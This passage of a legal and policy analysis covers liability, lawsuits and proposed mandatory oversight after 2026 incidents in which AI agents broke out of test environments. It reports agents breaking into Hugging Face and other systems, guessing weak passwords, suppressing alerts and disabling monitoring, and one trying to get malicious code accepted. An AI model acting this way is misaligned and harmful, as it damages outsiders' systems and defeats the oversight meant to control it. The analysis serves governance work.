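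The same monitoring that would be wasteful becomes obligatory when the possible loss is a hundred times larger. Whether it is obligatory also depends on how likely a careful tester would have thought a break-in was beforehand. If a tester had reasonably put the chance at 0.1 per cent, even a perfect network check would have been worth only $1,000, and the tester would not have been obliged to run it. The accidents of 2026 make such a low estimate harder to defend.

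Real cases are harder to decide because nobody has reliable figures for *P* or *L*. Still, Anthropic has conceded that careful checks of every internet connection and live monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem at Irregular sooner. A connection check takes little effort, so a court could easily find that leaving it out was careless. The precautions that OpenAI adopted after July are less useful to a claimant, since US courts generally do not accept later measures as proof of earlier negligence, though they may accept them as proof that a precaution was possible if the defendant denies it.

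### Losses that a victim may be unable to recover

Courts usually refuse compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1973), a digger cut the power to a factory. The owner recovered the value of the metal ruined in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on metal it would have melted during the rest of the power cut. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a large gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage.

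The victim of a break-in usually loses staff time and sales, and has to pay outside experts. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and replace stolen credentials, but the attack left its servers intact. The company could argue that an intrusion into a server damages property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. A customer who lost business because a hacked service was offline would have an even weaker claim.

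The rule is meant to prevent one careless act from leading to an unlimited number of claims. Companies can still agree on compensation by contract, so Anthropic and Irregular could settle between themselves who pays for a faulty set-up, but the third parties whose systems the models enter have no such contract.

### Strict liability for a dangerous activity

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. US courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Many of them, including California's, decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, and no single factor is decisive.

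| Factor | For strict liability when safeguards are off | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | In AISI's test with open internet access, about one run in 12 involved an unsanctioned action | Anthropic found break-ins in only 6 of 141,006 runs |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | A model can attack many systems within hours | The known accidents of 2026 injured nobody |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | OpenAI's agents used a flaw that nobody knew about | A simple check would have prevented the break-ins at Irregular |
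| The activity is uncommon | Few organisations run frontier models without safeguards | Companies often pay people to attack test systems |
| The place is unsuitable | A machine that can reach the internet is a bad place to test attacks | A properly sealed laboratory is the right place |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Strangers bear a risk that they did not accept | The tests reveal dangers before release and help defenders |

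The third factor is the most important for these tests. If ordinary care would have prevented the accident, negligence law already covers it. Strict liability would also cover accidents that happen because a model is capable enough to escape a well-built sandbox, and these will become more common as models improve. OpenAI's July test is an imperfect example of this because the company had missed warnings and left its reasoning monitors off.

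Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked despite knowing what might happen. American law is stricter than his comparison suggests, because the owner of a wild animal generally has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked.

A court would probably hesitate to impose strict liability for a cyber test. The newer *Restatement (Third)* limits strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to physical harm, so it may not cover data theft. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, reports that experts are divided between strict liability and negligence. For now, a negligence claim based on a specific missed check is easier to win.

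### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, on behalf of the people of California. He claims public nuisance and unfair competition, and does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. He can add up to 100 defendants he has not yet named.

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Bonta says the danger affects anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. OpenAI can reply that its agents broke into only a few systems and that it has since improved its safeguards.

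Courts have differed on whether nuisance law covers the marketing of dangerous products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order requiring paint makers to help pay for the removal of lead paint, because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. California's claim against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance case than either of these, because it concerns a dangerous activity that spread beyond the defendant's premises rather than a product that customers bought.

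California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes, under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it broke its own internal policies as well. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

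This claim may be easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because it depends on comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did. OpenAI has admitted that its reasoning monitors were not running on the July tests, so the dispute would be about what it promised. A specific assurance that it watches every cyber test would damage OpenAI's defense more than a general statement that it monitors its models.

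Bonta is seeking an injunction that would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The order would amount to a testing rule for one company. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the research model involved.

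Bonta seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend largely on how the court counts violations. Two defendants would owe $400,000 in total if the court counted each of the 80 occasions on which OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, and about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The accidents at Irregular support the claim that others had similar problems. But that is a weak legal defence because a whole industry can be careless, as Judge Hand said in 1932 about tugboat owners who had not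 fitted radios. The objection is stronger against the injunction, since an order binding only OpenAI would leave its competitors free to test as before.

No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case in November. OpenAI has not conceded the state's account of its motives, including the allegation that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The suit could still produce evidence, because a court can order a party to hand over documents. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

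### Other suits and inquiries

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more capable models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups also rely on California's unfair competition law and claim that the dangers forced them to divert resources from other work. The groups are asking for much more than Bonta, since a developer could comply with his proposed injunction by testing more safely. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

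Fifteen state attorneys general, including Florida's, sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve evidence, protect employees who report dangers and pause the tests that led to the breach until it can run them safely. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the model as "released", although OpenAI was testing it. The letter is not binding, but it puts OpenAI on notice, and a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in a later lawsuit.

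At the federal level, Hawley has opened a Senate investigation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Some of the experts who spoke to Johnson think the FTC could treat an agent's break-in as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of that kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Like Bonta, it would have an easier case if a developer had made specific promises about its tests.

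### Dividing responsibility

In the Irregular cases, both companies made the accidents more likely. Irregular chose the fictional name that matched a real web address, and Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Either company could have checked the connection or read the records earlier.

Anthropic has promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible attitude to safety, but it leaves open whether Irregular is also liable. A court would examine the contract to see who had promised to isolate the machines, and would consider what each company could have known. Irregular was better placed to check its own network, while Anthropic knew more about how its models behave.

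The victims made mistakes too. Claude got in by guessing weak passwords and using pages that required no login, and the security company's scanner ran an unknown package that could access credentials. A weak password does not give a stranger permission to enter, but many courts reduce compensation if the victim's carelessness contributed to the loss.

Suppose a victim proves a recoverable loss of $1 million, and a California jury assigns 45 per cent of the fault to the developer, 45 per cent to the evaluator and 10 per cent to the victim. The victim can recover $900,000, and if the losses are financial, California law lets it collect all of that from either defendant. If the evaluator is too small to pay its share, the developer bears that cost instead of the victim, which gives developers a reason to inspect their evaluators.

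The supplier of faulty software is less likely to be sued. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in an outside supplier's software, but the supplier did not know about the flaw, and OpenAI chose to rely on the software to contain a hacking test. Software licences also usually limit what a customer can claim. The supplier would face a greater risk of liability if it had known about the flaw and concealed it.

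People harmed by a government test may find it harder to get compensation. The US government allows many negligence claims against itself, but not claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. If the National Security Agency weighed realism against isolation when designing a model test, it could argue that this was such a decision. A law that requires developers to send models to a government tester could specify who compensates outsiders for an accident.

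### What liability needs in order to work

The threat of a lawsuit makes a developer careful only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Someone must first notice the break-in, and at least two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed. The victim then has to learn whose model was responsible, which Hugging Face did not know when it disclosed the attack. The victim also needs a loss that the law compensates and a reason to sue. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 31 July that companies should be accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action at that time.

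A developer pays compensation only if all these conditions are met, so their probabilities multiply. If victims notice half of all break-ins, identify the developer in 80 per cent of those cases, and successfully sue in a quarter of the remaining cases, the developer pays for one break-in in ten. In the invented Hand example, the $5,000 network check prevented an expected loss of $15,000, but it would save this developer only $1,500 in compensation. A developer that considered only its legal costs would skip the check, even though doing so would be careless in law.

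Public lawsuits fill part of this gap, since Bonta can seek penalties without proving a particular victim's loss. He still had to learn of the incidents, and much of what he knows came from OpenAI's disclosures. A duty to notify victims would also help private claimants.

The defendant also has to be able to pay. A large developer could compensate the victims of an ordinary break-in, but one large claim could bankrupt a specialist evaluator. Even a rich company may not have enough assets to cover a catastrophe. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the nonprofits' complaint cites a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. Once a possible loss exceeds everything a developer owns, a larger loss would not increase the amount the developer could be made to pay.

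## Arguments for and against making oversight mandatory

Victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and many never do. Some politicians, campaigners and developers therefore want the law to require precautions in advance. Their opponents say compulsory rules could discourage testing, keep useful tools from defenders or give power to officials who lack the skill to use it. Both sides often argue about "AI regulation" in general, but an objection to requiring government approval of new models may not apply to a rule that test machines be disconnected from the internet.

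### Who wants compulsory rules

The Trump administration favours voluntary review, and its June order rules out using the new framework to require licences. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the president also rejected Amodei's September proposal to slow AI development, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Gottheimer wants a mandatory review before release. At his November event in Washington, he argued that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, MeriTalk reports. Some Republicans also criticize the developers. Senator Hawley called OpenAI's July test and its response "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

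The Electronic Frontier Foundation is more concerned with the tests themselves. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, its staff members Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) urge legislators to focus on "immediate, demonstrated risks" and to close the gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules". He wants the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and to notify organisations whose systems the models break into.

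Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes requiring outside tests for the largest models and letting the government block or reverse a release. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that a law should also include embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

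The sceptics include two research groups that favour free markets. The R Street Institute (2025) warned against restrictive regulation that would undermine AI's use in cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center wants lawmakers to look for engineering solutions before they write new rules. Both published these views before the accidents of 2026.

Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, about AI that automates AI research. They support more transparency and government expertise, but are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm, and want to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

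### The argument for compulsion

The supporters' main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous test exposes people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The developer bears only part of the cost if the test goes wrong.
3. Competition puts a cautious developer at a disadvantage.
4. Outsiders cannot verify what a developer tells them about its tests.
5. The law should therefore require precautions and have someone independent check them.

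Hugging Face, Services Australia and the companies that Claude entered had no say in the tests that reached them. A defender of the present system could reply that such organisations also benefit from testing, because it shows developers which safeguards to build. The risk is also small in most tests. But a test in a sealed network yields most of the same information, so outsiders can usually get the benefit without bearing the risk.

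The possible harm may also grow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is an executive's forecast, but the first premise holds even if he is wrong.

The premise about costs is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run, paid for monitoring and now faces California's lawsuit. Together these may well cost OpenAI more than the damage to Hugging Face, so reputation and liability can have an effect once the public knows what happened.

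Liability and reputation have much less effect on developers while an accident remains unknown. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, point out that developers detected most of the incidents only long afterwards because they monitored their tests poorly. Liability and reputation can even give a developer a reason to monitor its tests less closely, because it will then learn of fewer accidents that it might have to pay for.

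Competition can also put developers that monitor their models at a disadvantage. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes an extra 20 per cent of computing power. At that rate, a developer can do about 17 per cent less of the monitored work than a rival that has the same number of chips but skips monitoring. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present race between a few unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive calls for restraint.

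Amodei accepts that companies can race to the bottom, but believes they can also race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits this account.

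Competition can encourage some precautions, but it is least likely to encourage the ones that outsiders can't see. Recruits, for example, can't reward a company for monitoring a particular test because they can't see whether it did. The blogger Zvi adds, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company racing to the front of the field to set a good example also drives its rivals to race.

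Even before the accidents, people worried that outsiders could not easily check a developer's claims. In May, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* to a safety system that depends on which chief executive is in charge. OpenAI's embedded evaluators are the best evidence against the fourth premise, although their first tasks do not include checking the isolation of cyber tests. The company could answer much of this objection by adding that check to their tasks.

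Even granting all four premises, mandatory rules may be unnecessary if companies can fix the problem themselves. OpenAI required monitoring for many tests within weeks of the attack, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance, according to Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*. Congress, by contrast, had passed no law on the subject by early December. Amodei wants legislation, but because laws take time, he urges companies to set standards together in the meantime (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

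Branch replies that voluntary frameworks cannot determine how much risk society should accept or create enforceable duties. The timing of OpenAI's repairs supports his argument, since the company made the main changes only after the attack, although its staff had seen warning signs since May. A company can also reverse its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. The speed of the repairs shows that the new precautions were feasible, which makes it harder to argue that a law requiring them would be too burdensome.

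### Objections mainly to review before release

The R Street Institute's concern about AI's role in cybersecurity applies most directly to a review that delays new models, because defenders have to wait for them too. Giving a few organisations early access would not help the many left out. A testing rule that only requires isolation and monitoring causes much less delay, though a permit requirement could hold up a large test.

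Government control over releases can also make customers nervous. In a letter reported by CyberScoop, US senators warned about sudden loss of access to American models through a "black-box" government process. They noted that a Chinese developer's share price nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls in June. The rise may have had other causes, but customers who suddenly lose access to a model have good reason to look for another supplier. A public procedure with a fixed deadline would make such interruptions easier to predict.

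Reviews of American models would not stop attackers from using foreign ones. Hugging Face's staff analysed the July attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model (Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*), and attackers can download such models too. A review could still give defenders a head start while American models are more capable, but Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier.

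This problem affects rules on testing less. Isolating tests run in the United States protects outsiders from those tests, whatever developers do in China. If legislators did not tie the rule to a particular developer, as EFF proposes, it would also cover an American company that tests GLM 5.2. The rule still could not prevent an accident in a foreign laboratory.

Another objection is that the NSA, as the reviewer, may want to use the flaws that a new model finds. In testimony two days after the June order, EFF's Guariglia (2026) warned that the government might withhold knowledge of software flaws to preserve opportunities for surveillance. He cited EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows that the NSA developed and lost control of. In 2017, criminals used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted British hospitals.

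Gottheimer's best answer is that the NSA has cleared staff and knows how real attackers work. Congress could use that knowledge while giving the final decision to a civilian body and setting a deadline for telling software maintainers about any flaws. A rule on testing largely avoids the conflict, because an inspector can examine a network without taking possession of the model.

An administration could also use its power over releases to punish a company it dislikes. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. Amodei wants to let officials block a release only over four named dangers and to add protections against political favouritism. A right to appeal to a court would help, though a company could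 lose months of sales while it waited. Officials could abuse the power to halt tests in a similar way, but a written list of required precautions would leave them less room to do so.

### Objections mainly to rules on testing

A developer that needs a permit for every dangerous test may run fewer tests, or avoid asking how dangerous its model is. The public could then get a model whose abilities nobody has measured properly. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring only cheap precautions for ordinary tests and requiring permits only for large tests of the most capable models. A review before release would also help, because a developer that has to submit test results cannot skip the tests. Such a review would not cover a model the developer never plans to release.

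A deeper objection is that nobody knows how to make these tests safe. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like the July attack, and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues disagree, arguing that familiar practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the attack.

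The evidence supports EFF on most of the accidents. A network check would have found the open connection at Irregular, and OpenAI could have stopped its test in June. Toner has the better case on the escape, because the agents used a flaw that nobody knew about. As models become better at finding such flaws, known precautions may stop fewer escapes. For now, these precautions can prevent simple accidents and give staff more time to stop the others.

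People also disagree about whom the rules should cover. Lehane would apply frontier safety requirements to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt startups and small developers, sparing them costs that large companies can absorb more easily. But neither Irregular nor AISI is a frontier laboratory, and both had accidents. To cover such accidents, a duty to isolate tests would have to apply to whoever runs them, or make the developer responsible for every place where its model runs without safeguards.

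OpenAI's support for regulation has also attracted suspicion. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, one expert said preventing a catastrophe might be one of its motives but questioned whether it was the only one. A company with mixed motives can still propose a good rule, and legislators can guard against favouritism by asking whether each requirement reduces the danger to outsiders or only makes it harder for new companies to compete.

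### Objections to both

Either kind of oversight could discourage disclosure if companies fear being punished for what they report. But voluntary disclosure can be slow, as it was after the July attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues for stronger requirements to share information.

OpenAI now accepts a narrow duty of this kind. Under Lehane's proposal, a developer would have to notify an organisation in writing if a model gets past the organisation's security controls during development or testing and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies. The Medicare break-in probably does too, although a company could argue that reading a few program files was not material. AISI's most serious case would not qualify, because the agent tried to persuade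 a maintainer to accept malicious code and never got past any security controls. A duty to report attempted as well as successful break-ins would cover it.

Any authority faces a shortage of skilled staff. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The Mercatus Center asks lawmakers to consider, before they adopt a rule, whether an agency has the technical tools to enforce it.

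The shortage matters more for release reviews than for sandbox checks, because few people can judge what a new frontier model can do. Checking a sandbox also takes skill, but many security engineers can test whether a machine reaches the internet. In its comments on OpenAI's plan for federal rules, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the plan would let developers release a model if the US testing centre missed its deadline.

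Bringing in outside help would ease the shortage but not end it. Amodei would let governments authorise and inspect private evaluators. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards for evaluating frontier models. These centres do long-term work for the government, and some already employ people with security clearances.

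Finally, any rule can become outdated. Amodei takes this seriously and cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. For these reasons, Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules.

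His change of mind is easier to defend for tests than for releases. The accidents of 2026 revealed specific faults in test environments, while someone reviewing a release still has to predict how millions of people will use the model. Capability thresholds for release also depend on benchmarks that soon become too easy for new models. A duty to keep tests away from other people's systems should remain useful for longer, although the technical methods will change.

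If a law leaves the details to a regulator, they are easier to update but can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology cites the example of a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A law on testing could avoid a similar gap by listing a few precautions that apply immediately and letting the regulator replace them later.

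### Five designs and three incidents

The table applies five forms of oversight to the three best-documented cases of 2026. The row on company policy describes the rules as they stood. The other entries are judgements about what would probably have happened if each form had been in force since January. They assume that the parties obeyed the rules, and that the rules on testing covered outside evaluators and government institutes. They also benefit from hindsight, since legislators writing in January might, for example, have banned direct internet connections but overlooked OpenAI's package service.

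| Design | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy (for AISI, its own rules) | Did not prevent or shorten the attack; OpenAI had left its reasoning monitors off | Did not prevent or shorten the break-ins; Anthropic found them in a later search | Shortened the harm; general security monitoring led staff to stop the runs |
| Liability only | Punished at most; California sued four months later | Perhaps punished; a victim must first learn of the break-in | Probably no effect; AISI found no resulting real-world harm |
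| Mandatory reporting | Possibly prevented the break-in, if near misses counted and the authority acted quickly | Would not have prevented or shortened the break-ins; nobody knew of them at the time | Would not have prevented or shortened the harm; staff stopped the runs soon after noticing |
| Audited rules on testing | Probably shortened the attack, and perhaps prevented the break-in | Probably prevented the break-ins with a network check | Probably prevented most of the actions by restricting internet access |
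| Licensing before release | Probably no effect; one model was already public and OpenAI never meant to release the other | Probably no effect; the fault was in the test network | Probably no effect; a licence does not control a government test |

In the OpenAI case, mandatory reporting might have prevented the break-in, because a report on what staff saw on 27 June could have reached the authority beforehand. The authority would also have needed enough expertise to recognise the danger and the power to stop the test.

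Audited testing rules do best in all three cases because they apply to the test environment itself. This judgement is least certain for OpenAI, where the agents might still have escaped through the unknown flaw and much would have depended on a compulsory halt in June. An annual audit could not guarantee these results, because a tester might leave its monitors off between visits. The tester would have to keep records showing that the monitors were running during each test.

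Licensing does badly in the three cases partly because all of them are accidents during tests, while licensing is mainly meant to prevent misuse of released models. For example, a licensing authority might have demanded stronger safeguards against the cover story that the spies used in 2025.
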